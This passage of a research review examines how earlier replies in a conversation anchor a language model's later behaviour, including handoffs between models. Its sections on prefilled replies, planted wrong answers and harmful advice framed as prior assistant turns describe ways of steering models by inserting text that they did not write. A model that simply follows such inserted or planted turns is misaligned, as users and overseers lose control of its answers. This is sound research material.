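Here *a*ₛ is the short-history action, *a*ₗ is the full-history action and *C*ₛ is the short history. π is the probability that the model in training gives an action, and π₀ is the probability that the original model gives it. β sets the strength of the preference, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the short-history action becomes more likely and the full-history action less likely, relative to the original model. The short history is the input for both actions, so the model learns to avoid the kind of action that a long history produces, even though training never includes a long history.

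The researchers collected 1,000 pairs per environment and trained about 0.4% of the model's parameters. After training, Qwen's score rose from 68.9 to 72.5 with periodic clearing and from 54.4 to 59.0 with the full history. The full-history score was still well below the untrained model's score with only six rounds in view.

Llama's score with clearing rose only from 59.2 to 59.8, and its score with the full history fell slightly. This is hard to reconcile with the theory, because a long history had hurt Llama about as much as Qwen. The researchers also trained and tested on the same eight environments, so some of Qwen's gain may come from familiarity with them. To limit this, they cut the trainable parameters to 0.02% of the total, and Qwen still scored 71.0, but that doesn't replace a test on new environments.

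### What the attention weights can't show

Diagonal attention fell by about 7% with periodic clearing and by more than 10% after training. With the full history, it fell by 14.5% after training. Wan and colleagues say they have not proved that diagonal attention causes the poor performance.

The pattern has other possible explanations. Agents often write every reply in the same layout, so the tenth token of an earlier reply may be the most relevant one to attend to when generating a new tenth token. Clearing the history also leaves fewer old replies to attend to and brings the original instructions closer. Training is better evidence than clearing because it reduced diagonal attention more than it reduced attention to the earlier replies in general. But training could also have changed the attention and the actions separately.

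Diagonal attention also differs from the activity of an induction head, which finds a matching token wherever it is. The diagonal measure only compares positions. The two coincide when replies begin alike and stay aligned, as they would if an agent were repeating itself.

A maze experiment in the same study gives better evidence of cause. Wan and colleagues started agents from the same square with the same goal, but inserted one of two sets of earlier moves. One set went efficiently towards that starting square (left, left, up, up) and the other went back and forth (right, left, right, left). The agents did much worse after the back-and-forth moves.

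After that bad start, agents that saw the last six rounds scored 3.1, while agents whose history was periodically cleared scored 32.8. The inserted moves soon dropped out of the six-round window, so they can't have kept influencing the agent directly. Presumably the agent had copied them by then, and its own back-and-forth moves had replaced them in the window. With periodic clearing, the agent occasionally saw only one earlier move, which isn't enough to show a loop.

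This experiment is the closest in this section to a handoff, because the agent had not chosen the earlier moves. It shows that an agent's history can change what the agent does next, although the pattern was a series of moves and not a format.

### Evidence about who is speaking

Another explanation is that the earlier replies are evidence of what sort of assistant the model should continue as. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, propose that a language model first learns to imitate the many kinds of characters in its training text, and that later training makes one of them, a helpful assistant, the default. Marks and colleagues work at Anthropic and say the general idea is not original to them.

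The default isn't one fixed character. Training leaves the model with a range of possible assistants, some likelier than others, and *The Persona Selection Model* lists earlier conversation among the things that shift these probabilities. One way to write this is Bayes' rule:

P(character | earlier replies) ∝ P(character) × P(earlier replies | character)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are only two possible assistants. The careful one breaks a comma rule 5% of the time and the careless one breaks it 60% of the time. At the start, the model gives the careful assistant a probability of 90%, so its next reply has about a 90% chance of keeping the rule. After two replies that break the rule, the weights are

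careful: 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.00225

careless: 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036

The probability of the careful assistant has dropped to about 6%, and the chance that the next reply keeps the rule to 43%. Two replies that kept the rule would have raised both, which would fit the gains some models made when they continued a stronger model's conversation.

If this explanation is right, two replies that broke the comma rule should also make the model more likely to break a word limit that both replies had respected, because a careless assistant would be careless about other rules too. Copying would not produce this effect. The individual rule results from the handoff experiment could show whether it happens.

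Marks and colleagues cite research that found directions in a model's internal state corresponding to traits such as sycophancy. Examples in the prompt can strengthen these directions, and strengthening them artificially produces the trait. They also cite other research that found that emotional conversations can move a model away from its usual assistant character, and that it then behaves less like an assistant.

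However, these results concern personality, and nobody has shown that a tag or a run of commas affects a model in the same way. Much of the other evidence that Marks and colleagues give concerns training rather than conversation. They also say they are unsure how complete the account is.

The account is also hard to test because it can be made to fit many apparent counterexamples. When Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, it answered no and then immediately corrected itself. People don't usually do this, but Marks and colleagues suggest that the model was trying to play a consistent assistant and failing.

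A character who answers "EU" to every question is not very plausible, and a copying circuit explains that behaviour more simply. But before copying the earlier replies, Hermes wrote out an inference that the assistant must be programmed to avoid negative statements.

### Text to continue and text to consult

The same words may affect a model differently depending on how a prompt presents them. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this with eight pieces of bad advice about money or extreme sports. In one version of the prompt, each piece of advice was the response to a question, and the prompt ended with a new question and a space for the next response. In the other, the same advice appeared as excerpts from documents to consult.

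The researchers then asked Gemini 3.1 Pro 64 questions, many of them unrelated to the advice, and another model judged whether the answers were harmful. With the excerpts, less than 1% of the answers were harmful. With the question-and-response version, the rate was 30 percentage points higher for money and about 32 points higher for sports. The gap appeared in all ten sets of advice they tried for each topic.

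The text alone was therefore not enough to change Gemini's behaviour. Nor was the question-and-answer layout, which had no effect when a label described the answers as bad examples or as other people's cases. But when the researchers added a request to continue in the same style, the rate with the excerpts rose from 0% to 68%.

The effect depended heavily on the model. Grok 4.1 showed a smaller gap, and GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showed none. Liu and colleagues point out that ordinary instruction-following could explain part of their results, since a model that follows a request to continue harmful advice will produce harmful advice.

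One result seems to count against applying this to handoffs. When Liu and colleagues put the bad advice into genuine assistant turns without asking the models to continue, Gemini and Grok gave harmful answers less than 5% of the time. A suffix model is in much the same position, because the earlier replies are assistant turns and nobody has asked it to imitate them.

But developers train models not to give harmful advice, and they don't do comparable training against using commas or French. Camassa and Shiller's models copied earlier replies even though the user had asked for something else. Models evidently continue a harmless pattern without being asked to, so the results from Liu and colleagues probably understate how easily a format carries over.

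### Does a model trust the assistant's turns more than the user's?

Anchoring would be easier to explain if models generally gave more weight to the assistant's statements than to the user's. Pan, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested this in 52 models in *User-Assistant Bias in LLMs*, using conversations in which the two disagree. For example, the user might say that a cup is red and the assistant that it is blue, and the user then asks what colour it is. The user and the assistant each made the later claim equally often.

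They scored each model with

(*N*ᵤ − *N*ₐ) / (*N*ᵤ + *N*ₐ)

where *N*ᵤ is the number of answers that match the user and *N*ₐ is the number that match the assistant. A score of 1 means that the model always sides with the user, and −1 means that it always sides with the assistant.

Most models trained to follow instructions leaned towards the user. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 scored close to 0.8, meaning they sided with the user about nine times in ten. Models with no such training, models trained to reason before answering, and the Claude 4 models were close to neutral. The GPT-5 models leaned towards the user slightly or not at all.

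To find out why models tend to side with the user, Pan and colleagues gave two small models further training. Training on human preferences strengthened the tendency, and training on worked reasoning weakened it. In a sample of reasoning from two other models, the most common approach was to report the latest value, whoever had given it.

A general preference for the assistant's turns therefore can't explain anchoring, at least in these models. But the test used conflicting facts, and a model might repeat the user's claim about a cup while still copying the assistant's format.

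The effects of training also only partly fit Camassa and Shiller's findings. Preference training made OLMo better at resisting contrary replies, as expected if it gave the user's words more weight. Reasoning also made Hermes and GPT-5.2 much better at resisting them, even though reasoning models lean less towards the user. Reasoning probably helps in some other way, perhaps by making the model more likely to detect the conflict.

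The habit of reporting the latest value may be more relevant. It is the right way to track a cup's colour when each new statement replaces the last. If a model applied the same habit to rules and behaviour, it would treat the assistant's recent replies as an update to the user's older rule. That would fit the trials in which the contrary replies came after the instruction.

### Which explanations can be true together?

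Most of these explanations can be true at the same time. Copying circuits and function vectors are mechanisms inside the model, while "the model treats earlier replies as examples" describes what those mechanisms achieve. Inferring what the assistant is like could use similar mechanisms, since a model can represent both a task and a personality trait as a direction in its internal state. The framing of the text may affect how strongly any of these processes influences the reply.

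The explanations still make different predictions about the cast-iron pan conversation:

| Change to the two earlier replies | If the model copies tokens | If it treats replies as examples | If it infers a careless assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the commas but change the wording, so that the new reply is unlikely to reuse any phrase | Fewer commas in the new reply | Commas continue | Commas continue |
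| Remove the commas but make both replies too long | No extra commas | The new reply is too long but has no extra commas | More broken rules of every kind, including commas |
| Move both replies into the user's message and label them as someone else's drafts | Reused phrases keep their commas | Probably fewer commas | Fewer commas |

Different habits may have different causes. Copying is the best-supported explanation for repeated exact strings, because exact copying failed when researchers disabled the heads. Function vectors could plausibly explain why a reply's language or style persists, but researchers have tested them mostly on one-word answers. Inference about the assistant is the most natural explanation for general laxness in following rules, but it has the least direct evidence.

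Disabling heads requires access to a model's weights, and only two of the nine models in the handoff experiment, DeepSeek-v3.2 and Qwen-2.5-72B, have published weights. Changing the earlier replies doesn't require weights, so anyone who can send a conversation to the other seven models could run the tests in the table on them.

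## Does it matter who wrote the earlier turns?

Who wrote the earlier replies could matter in two ways. A stronger model usually writes better replies, and a model may follow its own text more closely than another model's. In the chat experiment by Khraishi and colleagues, the weakest models gained most from finishing other models' conversations. But each handoff changed both the quality of the earlier replies and their authorship, so we can't tell from the scores which mattered.

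The evidence in this section is mostly indirect. One study examined real handoffs from one model to another, but it measured whether the finished work was correct, not whether the second model kept the first one's format.

### Taking over a coding task

That study is *The Handoff Tax*, by a team at Amazon Web Services. The team used the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a test built from real problems reported in open-source software. In each task, an agent reads the code, runs commands and edits files, and a program then checks whether the repair works.

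The researchers tested two pairs of models, each with a cheap, weaker model and an expensive, stronger one: Claude Haiku 4.5 with Claude Opus 4.7, and GPT-5.6 Luna with GPT-5.6 Sol. In an escalation, the weaker model starts and the stronger one finishes, while a downshift reverses the order.

The researchers chose seven switch points based on how long the starting model usually runs, because Haiku takes far more steps than Luna and switching both at the same step would not have been comparable. The earliest was the step by which 5% of the starting model's solo runs had ended, and the latest was the step by which half had. On tasks of medium difficulty, the switch points ranged from step 35 to 66 for Haiku and from step 8 to 11 for Luna. The researchers compared results only on tasks that were still unfinished at the switch.

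The second model always received the files as the first had left them. The researchers varied what else it received:

- the full history of commands, results and reasoning, with no notice that the model had changed
- a summary by the outgoing model
- a summary by the incoming model
- no history, only the original task and a note that a previous agent had worked on it

With 500 tasks, this came to 58,000 runs. To compare the pairs, the researchers calculated how much of the gap between the weak and the strong model each handoff recovered:

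recovery = 100 × (*R* − *R*ᵥᵥ) / (*R*ₛ − *R*ᵥᵥ)

Here *R* is the pass rate after the handoff, *R*ᵥᵥ is the weak model's pass rate alone and *R*ₛ is the strong model's, all on the same tasks. When Sol took over Luna's files without the history, it passed 79.7% of the tasks. Luna alone passed 58.7% and Sol alone 83.7%, so the recovery was

100 × (79.7 − 58.7) / (83.7 − 58.7) = 100 × 21 / 25 = 84%

The table gives the pass rates, with recovery in brackets. Some recoveries differ by a point or two from what the pass rates imply, because the researchers calculated recovery at each switch point and then averaged the results.

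| Handoff | Weak alone | Strong alone | Full history | Summary by outgoing model | Summary by incoming model | Files only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku to Opus | 60.7% | 79.2% | 69.2% (47%) | 71.8% (60%) | 69.6% (49%) | 72.4% (64%) |
| Luna to Sol | 58.7% | 83.7% | 67.5% (36%) | 68.8% (40%) | 68.8% (40%) | 79.7% (84%) |
| Opus to Haiku | 54.6% | 75.8% | 65.6% (50%) | 66.8% (56%) | 63.7% (42%) | 60.9% (28%) |
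| Sol to Luna | 63.6% | 85.8% | 81.0% (79%) | 79.8% (72%) | 80.4% (75%) | 75.4% (53%) |

Dropping the history helped a strong model that took over from a weak one, raising recovery from 47% to 64% for the Claude pair and from 36% to 84% for the GPT pair. But it hurt a weak model that took over from a strong one, lowering recovery from 50% to 28% and from 79% to 53%.

These differences are unlikely to be due to chance. Without the history, Opus's pass rate was 3.1 points higher (95% interval 1.3 to 5.0) and Sol's was 12.2 points higher (9.2 to 15.4). Haiku's was 4.7 points lower and Luna's was 5.6 points lower, and those intervals also exclude zero.

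For the Claude pair, escalating with the full history also cost more per task than discarding Haiku's work at the switch and starting again with Opus would have ($1.61 against $0.90), mostly because Haiku's long history made every Opus step more expensive. Restarting would also have passed more tasks. For the GPT pair, continuing was cheaper than restarting ($0.36 against $0.51) but passed far fewer tasks.

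### What did the strong model inherit?

These results fit anchoring. Opus and Sol both did worse after a handoff than without one, and removing the earlier text reduced the loss. Opus scored 10 points below its no-switch baseline with the full history and about 7 points below with only the files. For Sol, the gap shrank from 16 points to about 4.

Both models also recovered less of the gap when the switch came later. With the full history, Opus recovered 57% after the three earliest switches and 39% after the four latest, while Sol went from 44% to 30%. With only the files, recovery fell less, from 69% to 60% for Opus and from 87% to 82% for Sol. A longer history from a weak model therefore did more harm than the files alone can explain.

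But the history also contains information, including the weak model's mistakes. If Luna attributes a bug to the wrong file early on, Sol may fail because it relies on that diagnosis, even if it copies none of Luna's working habits.

The summaries help separate these possibilities, because a summary removes most of the formatting and repeated wording of the old steps but keeps the conclusions. If Sol had mainly copied the form of Luna's steps, a summary should have helped almost as much as dropping the history. Summaries raised recovery only from 36% to 40%, a change that could easily be chance, so Sol was probably misled by Luna's conclusions.

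The step counts also support this. The published averages imply that Sol took about a further seven steps after receiving the full history, eight after a summary by Luna and 15 after receiving only the files, compared with about 17 when it does a whole task alone. When Sol had Luna's history or summary, it seems to have treated much of the investigation as finished.

The Claude pair is harder to interpret. Haiku's summary helped Opus nearly as much as dropping the history did, which would be expected if copying were the cause. But Opus's own summary of the same history hardly helped, and Opus took about 27 further steps whether it saw the full history or only the files.

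The comparison is also flawed because only the files-only version included a note that a previous agent had done the work. For the Claude escalation, the researchers tested a similar note by keeping the full history and telling Opus that a different model had produced it. On a slightly different set of tasks, recovery rose from 48% to 55% with the note, compared with 64% when they dropped the history. The note could therefore account for seven of the 16 points, although a difference that small may be noise. They did not try this with the GPT pair.

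They also ran each task only once under each condition, so we cannot tell which tasks a handoff reliably causes to fail and which failed by chance.

The downshifts show how useful the history can be as information. Without it, Haiku took 1.6 times as many steps after the switch as with a summary by Opus, and Luna took twice as many as with one by Sol. The weak models presumably had to rediscover what the strong ones had already found. Good earlier steps may also have served as examples, but the experiment can't separate the two benefits.

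It also can't show whether Opus has trouble with other models' work in general or only with bad work. The researchers could have distinguished the two by giving Opus a history from an equally strong model, or by replacing Opus's own history with a summary halfway through a task, but they did neither.

### Conversations and web searches

The same team tried handoffs on two other kinds of task, always with the full history. The first used 535 conversations in which the user reveals the requirements for a task, such as writing a program or a database query, one message at a time. Opus recovered 86% of the gap when it took over from Haiku, far more than the 47% in the coding study. Haiku recovered only 31% when it took over from Opus.

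The researchers argue that no model can solve these tasks until the last requirement is given, so the result depends mostly on the model that finishes. This explanation also fits the recovery that Canaverde and colleagues saw when a new rule replaced an old one.

The programming tasks were a partial exception. Opus closed 85% of the gap when it took over after the first message, but only 56% when it took over just before the last. By then, Haiku had written several versions of the program, and Opus may have patched the latest one when it should have started over.

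The other extension used 200 questions that require long web searches. With the GPT pair, escalation recovered 95.8% of the gap and downshift 56.7%. Sol needed 30.4 more steps after Luna's searches, compared with 33.4 when it started from scratch. A weak model's history is therefore not harmful in itself. Much of Luna's history was web pages, which contain the same facts whichever model finds them. Even so, escalation cost more than discarding Luna's search and starting again.

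### When better reasoning doesn't help

A stronger model's work does not always help a weaker one. *Off-Trajectory Reasoning* (Li and Goyal, 2025) gave each of ten open models the beginning of a stronger model's reasoning, up to 80% of the full text, on maths problems that the weaker model could solve at most once in eight attempts. On the problems that were this hard for all ten, no model solved more than 9.2%.

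Some of the models had been trained to imitate the answers of one of the stronger models, but they did no better when that model wrote the reasoning.

Li and Goyal also tested whether models could recover from a distraction. They took problems that all 15 of their models had solved in every attempt, and interrupted each model's reasoning with the start of its own reasoning about a different question. The models then solved 74.9% of the problems on average. AM-Thinking-32B, the best at maths on its own, solved only 33.4%, while the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B solved 98.4%.

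So a model's own text can mislead it, even without a handoff. The result also agrees with Camassa and Shiller's finding that general ability poorly predicts resistance. But abandoning an irrelevant line of reasoning is a different task from dropping a bad format.

### Does a model defend its own answer?

Models change an answer less often when they can see that they gave it. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which Gemma 3 12B chose between two possible latitudes for a city, received advice supposedly from another model, and then gave a final answer. Gemma changed its answer in 13.1% of trials when its first answer was visible and in 32.5% when "xx" replaced it.

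Simple copying can't explain all of this. In an easier task, Gemma had to say which of two numbers was even, and the researchers sometimes presented the wrong answer as the one it had given. Averaged over the different kinds of advice, Gemma rejected the false answer 74.5% of the time but changed its real answer only 8.8% of the time. It was evidently still using the question, although it kept the obviously wrong answer about a quarter of the time.

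Testing whether authorship itself matters requires keeping the answer the same and changing only its supposed source. Wang and Koch (2026) did this in *Beyond Sycophancy* with 78 moral dilemmas that models answered on a seven-point scale. They planted an answer the model had not favoured and described it as the model's own previous answer, the user's answer or another AI's answer. They counted the model as adopting the planted answer if it then gave that answer a higher probability than its original choice.

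GPT-4o adopted 91% of the answers labelled as its own, 44% of those labelled as the user's and 17% of those labelled as another AI's. Yet when the user and the assistant disagreed about a fact, it usually sided with the user. In a smaller test, GPT-4o adopted 80.6% of the answers introduced with both "Note that" and "your", but only 13.3% when the researchers removed "your".

The effect was much weaker in newer models. The gap between the model's own supposed answers and another AI's was 74 points for GPT-4o, but 27 for Qwen-3.7-Max and 5 for GPT-5.4.

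A suffix model normally receives the earlier replies as if they were its own. Wang and Koch's results suggest that telling it another model wrote them could weaken their influence, especially in older models. Opus did slightly better when told that another model had done Haiku's work, which is compatible with this. But a model might defend a moral opinion to stay consistent, and may not do the same for commas or tags.

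### Reacting to text without a label

A model may also react differently to its own text when nothing says who wrote it. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured how uncertain models were about the next token, using a quantity called entropy:

*H* = −Σ *p* log *p*

The sum covers every possible next token, and *p* is the probability the model gives each one. The entropy is 0.69 if two tokens each have a probability of 50%, but only about 0.06 if one has 99% and the other 1%.

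Five open models answered the same 20 prompts, and each model then processed all five sets of answers. Every model was more certain when processing its own answers than any other model's. Because this held for all five, the difference can't come from one model writing unusually predictable text.

The difference was close to zero in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest, at 0.1 to 0.4, in those with about 70 billion. For Llama-3.1-70B, it was greatest when the text appeared in an assistant turn. The version of Llama without chat training showed no such difference.

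Surprise seems to be part of the explanation. Models internally track how unexpected the latest token was, and when Asvin G. and Lindsey artificially strengthened this signal, the models became less certain about what came next. A model will usually find another model's phrasing more surprising than its own, and this difference could produce the effect even if the model never identifies who wrote the text.

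When asked, Llama could also identify whether someone else had supplied the opening words of its answer, though it used a different mechanism for this. After a vague request such as "Think of a food", Llama tends to select a topic before it writes anything, and its answer to the question about authorship depended on whether the text matched that topic. The researchers replaced its stored representation of the user's message with one from a request about a specific food. This could make Llama deny writing an answer it had written, even if they made the change after the answer was complete.

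Nobody has tested whether greater certainty makes a model stick more closely to a pattern. If it does, a model's own replies should anchor it more strongly than another model's, and handing the conversation to another model would loosen the protocol. Asvin G. and Lindsey did not measure whether models kept a format, and a model can be very certain of a next token that breaks the pattern. The models they studied were also well behind today's best.

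### Noticing foreign text and departing from it

A model may notice that it did not write an earlier reply and still go along with it. One experiment in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) measured noticing and going along separately, using harmless preferences such as the choice between wildflower gardens and manicured lawns. The researchers wrote 1,527 questions with the help of GPT-5, and for each of eight models kept only those on which the model chose the same option in all seven rewordings.

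They then inserted text that the model had not written and presented it as the model's own. The text argued either for the option the model normally preferred or against it. Sometimes it was the start of the model's reasoning or of its answer. In the version most like a handoff, it was a complete earlier reply, and the user then asked for one final answer.

The model could give a final answer that didn't match the inserted text. Separately, the researchers asked the model whether someone had tampered with its earlier words, and counted the answer "not me" as noticing the tampering.

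To vary the style, they had four other models rephrase the inserted text while keeping its position and arguments. They measured the effects as odds ratios. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so an odds ratio of 4.7 would raise a 10% chance to about 34%.

| What the researchers changed | Effect on noticing | Effect on departing |
|---|---|---|
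| Another model rephrased the text | Odds ratios of 4.7 for Claude Opus 4.5, 5.7 for Sonnet 4.5 and 22.7 for Haiku 4.5, but 1.0 for Gemini 3 Flash | Small, and in different directions for different models |
| The text argued against the model's preference | Odds ratios of 1.7 to 3.7 in the same four models, not significant for Haiku | Odds ratios of 6.5 to 32.4 in all eight models |

The other four models almost never noticed the inserted text, so the researchers could not estimate what affected whether they noticed it. Even when the researchers had the text rewritten in capitals with many exclamation marks, DeepSeek V3 never noticed it and Haiku 4.5 noticed it about a fifth of the time, while Sonnet 4.5 noticed it every time.

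When a complete earlier reply argued against Opus 4.5's preference, the model noticed in only 9% of cases but departed from the reply in about a third. In the other two-thirds, it went along with an option that it had rejected in all seven rewordings of the question.

When Opus did notice an insertion, its explanation depended on what had been inserted. If it was visible reasoning, Opus mentioned unusual structure in 97% of cases, because it rarely writes a thinking tag for such a casual question. It mentioned structure in only 3% of cases when the insertion was a complete earlier reply, usually pointing instead to an unfamiliar voice or a contradiction between its two answers.

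This suggests that a model might detect from an unfamiliar layout that someone else wrote the earlier replies, but still keep the layout. It would be more likely to drop a format that conflicted with its own strong preferences or habits. Most models probably have no strong preference about whether an answer goes inside a tag, so a tag should carry over easily.

This is a prediction, because Wang and colleagues scored which option a model chose, not how it formatted its answer. In one of their examples, a habit did survive. The inserted reply praised manicured lawns in plain text, but Opus then chose the wildflower garden and put those words in bold, as it had in the original conversation. The researchers could check how common this is by counting the bold text and lists in the replies they already have. They could also compare replies that follow Opus's own wording with replies that follow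 another model's version of the same argument, which would separate the effect of the format from the effect of who wrote it.

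## How do other studies describe models that copy their context?

Claude Opus 4.5 often went along with an inserted reply that contradicted its own preference. Several research groups have found similar behaviour and used terms such as self-conditioning, pigeonholing and context pollution for it. These terms overlap in meaning, but the studies differ in what the model copies, whose text it copies, and whether copying makes the reply worse.

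None of these studies measured whether a model keeps a format after a handoff, so their evidence is indirect. Most of them do test whether the same model does better when the earlier text is missing or different, which is one part of the definition of anchoring.

### Errors that lead to more errors

A model becomes more likely to make a mistake when its earlier replies contain mistakes. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) calls this self-conditioning and measures it with a simple task. The prompt lists common five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. At each turn the user names a word, and the model adds that word's number to a running total.

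Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. But by the fifteenth turn even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs.

A small, constant error rate would also add up over a long task. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, the number of steps it can complete with probability *s* is

*H* = ln *s* / ln *p*

If a model's accuracy stayed at 99% per step, it would have an even chance of completing 69 steps without an error. But Sinha and colleagues found that accuracy per step fell as the conversation went on.

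To find out why, they replaced the model's earlier replies with invented ones, chose what share of the totals would be wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Only new errors counted against the model, so a reply was correct if it added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong. For example, if the last reply gave 40 instead of 50 and the next word is worth 7, 47 is correct.

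With an error-free history, the smaller models still got worse by turn 100, but models with over 200 billion parameters stayed nearly perfect. So a larger model can largely avoid the decline in accuracy over a long conversation. But when the history contained more wrong totals, accuracy fell in the large models too.

This is the same-length control that Camassa and Shiller's experiment lacked. Token copying also can't easily explain the result, because each new total is a different number and the model isn't repeating an old mistake. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the model drifts towards a personality that makes errors, which is close to the idea that a model infers from careless replies that the assistant is careless.

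Reasoning privately before answering removed the effect in Qwen3 models, which were equally accurate at turn 100 whether the earlier totals were right or wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have taught these models to aim for the right answer instead of the likeliest continuation, or that the models may work more independently because the software removes their reasoning from earlier turns. In models without this training, step-by-step reasoning did not remove the effect. Deleting earlier turns helped the models that didn't reason, but asking them to check their answers did not fully fix the problem.

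### Repeating a planted answer

Sometimes a model does repeat a specific mistake. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) studied conversations that already contained an answer nobody had corrected. In some trials the user suggested the answer, and in others it appeared as an earlier reply from the assistant.

Nam and colleagues tested GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 43 questions about shapes and 50 programming problems. On the shapes, average accuracy fell by 37% when the wrong answer came from the assistant and by 39% when it came from the user. On the programming problems, it fell by 36% and 45%. The drops of 38% and 40% that they give as their main result come from these figures.

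In a test on science questions with four options, seven small open models clearly copied wrong answers from earlier replies. The researchers had planted one of the three wrong options, chosen at random, in those replies. A model that went wrong for unrelated reasons would choose the planted option about a third of the time. After two planted replies, that option made up 45% to 87% of a model's wrong answers, and after ten it made up 75% to 99%. Forgetting is an unlikely explanation, because the user repeated the question before every reply.

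Repeating the wrong answer more times lowered accuracy further. In three of the small models, average accuracy on six multiple-choice tests fell by 10–42% after one wrong reply and by 24–62% after five. A model's accuracy on a question without the planted answer also did not reliably predict its accuracy with one, since a model could fail after seeing a wrong answer even on a question it otherwise got right reliably.

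Even a correct answer can narrow what a model writes. Nam and colleagues planted working but unusual solutions to five programming problems, then counted how many different programs each model wrote in 50 attempts. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the results were:

| Problem | No solution in the conversation | After five copies of one solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 27 | 1 |
| 4 | 45 | 4 |
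| 5 | 8 | 16 |

This is closer to keeping a format, because the model copies a way of doing the task rather than an error. The count is crude, since a program with one renamed variable counts as different. It is also unclear how a model should respond to a user who has asked the same question five times and accepted the same answer each time.

The same study compared how much the user and the assistant's earlier replies influenced the models. On 56 controversial claims, the models switched to the opposite view 28% of the time when it appeared as their own earlier reply, and 18% of the time when the user expressed it. When neither was present, they departed from their usual view less than 5% of the time.

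### Training on planted mistakes

Nam and colleagues also tried to fix the problem through training. Their main method was reinforcement learning that rewards a model for a correct final answer. They put wrong answers into the training conversations, so the model earned the reward only if it didn't follow them.

They report that this raised accuracy by 43% after the assistant's mistakes and by 60% after the user's, compared with the same training without planted errors. These are relative gains from a low base. Averaged over the published results, the absolute gains are roughly 15 and 20 percentage points. The gains were also uneven, with Qwen3-4B improving by about 18 points on social reasoning after the assistant's mistakes but not at all on logical reasoning.

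The new training method may have taught some models to avoid earlier answers instead of judging them. After three planted mistakes, Gemma-2-2B scored 4% on the science questions with ordinary training and 33.8% with the new method, close to the 33.3% expected from ruling out the planted option and guessing among the other three. Testing the trained models on conversations with *correct* earlier answers would show whether they had learned this shortcut. A model that always avoided earlier answers would be a bad choice to continue a conversation in which those answers were correct.

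The improvement also did not reliably help models correct their own mistakes over several attempts. Nam and colleagues point out that ignoring a bad answer only restores the ability a model already had, while a model that got a question wrong on its own may not know how to solve it.

### Early guesses that the model keeps

In those experiments, the user asked a complete question from the start. Real users often leave out details and add them later, and a model may fill the gaps with guesses. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* by splitting complete instructions into pieces.

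One of their problems asks how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs, at 20 an hour, if 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks only how long until Jay is ready for a snowball fight, and gives the numbers in later messages. Before the user mentions melting, a model might reasonably answer three hours. It then has to drop that answer, because the correct one is five.

The average drop of 39% mentioned earlier comes from this experiment, which covered 15 models and six kinds of task. The models reached 95.1% of their original performance when they received all the pieces in one message as a list, so the pieces contained enough information.

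The researchers ran each task ten times to separate ability from reliability. They defined aptitude as a model's score in its best runs (the 90th percentile) and unreliability as the gap between that score and the score in its worst runs (the 10th percentile). When the instructions arrived in pieces, aptitude fell by 16% and unreliability rose by 112%.

Laban and colleagues also tried repeating the information, which helps to separate forgetting from reliance on earlier replies. These are the average scores on four of the tasks:

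| How the model received the instructions | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| All at once, in the original wording | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All at once, as a list of pieces | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per turn, repeating the earlier pieces each time | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| One piece per turn, then all of them again at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |

In the last row, the final message restated every requirement, so the model didn't need the earlier turns to find them. GPT-4o still scored 14 points lower than when it received the same list in a new conversation, so something in the earlier conversation lowered its score. Laban and colleagues list several likely causes, including answering too early and then relying too much on those answers.

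The number of turns alone doesn't seem to lower performance. When models translated a document two sentences at a time, performance did not fall, because each new message added to the earlier translation without changing it.

Reasoning didn't help OpenAI's o3 or DeepSeek-R1 here, and they lost about as much performance as the other models. It had fully protected the Qwen3 models in the running-total task, probably because that task gives the model everything it needs at each turn. When a request is incomplete, a model that reasons can still guess wrong. o3 and DeepSeek-R1 also wrote replies that were 33% longer on average. Laban and colleagues found that longer replies tend to contain more assumptions, which the model may later confuse with the user's requirements.

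Later work supports the view that models retain the ability. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, trained models on instructions split into pieces, using each model's own behaviour on the complete instructions rather than a stronger model's. Models with 3 to 14 billion parameters then reached 92–100% of their single-message performance. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, agree that models retain the ability, but attribute the failures to a misunderstanding between the user and the model.

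### What happens when the replies are removed?

Laban and colleagues didn't delete the earlier replies, so they could not show directly how much harm those replies did. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) took 103 of the same split maths problems, kept the user's messages and replaced each earlier reply with a short placeholder. Performance partly recovered. On some of the problems they now solved, the models had previously relied on a detail they had invented in an earlier turn.

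Huang and colleagues use the name context pollution for errors, false facts and habits of style that spread from earlier replies to later ones. To see how much models need those replies at all, they took 350 real conversations of five to ten rounds and had four models answer with five versions of the history:

- the full conversation
- the user's messages, with a one-sentence summary of each reply
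- only the most recent message and reply
- the user's messages, with a placeholder for each reply
- nothing except the current message

GPT-5 then compared each answer based on a shorter history with the answer based on the full one. Summaries and keeping only the most recent exchange both did about as well as the full text or better for three of the four models on quality, and for all four on staying on topic. Placeholders did worse, and deleting everything was clearly harmful. The standard for "about as well" was lenient, since it allowed a gap of up to ten percentage points between the two confidence intervals.

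The models could manage with so little partly because 36.4% of the later user messages were new requests that made sense on their own. Summaries also made the answers about a quarter shorter, in part because the models no longer revisited what they had already said.

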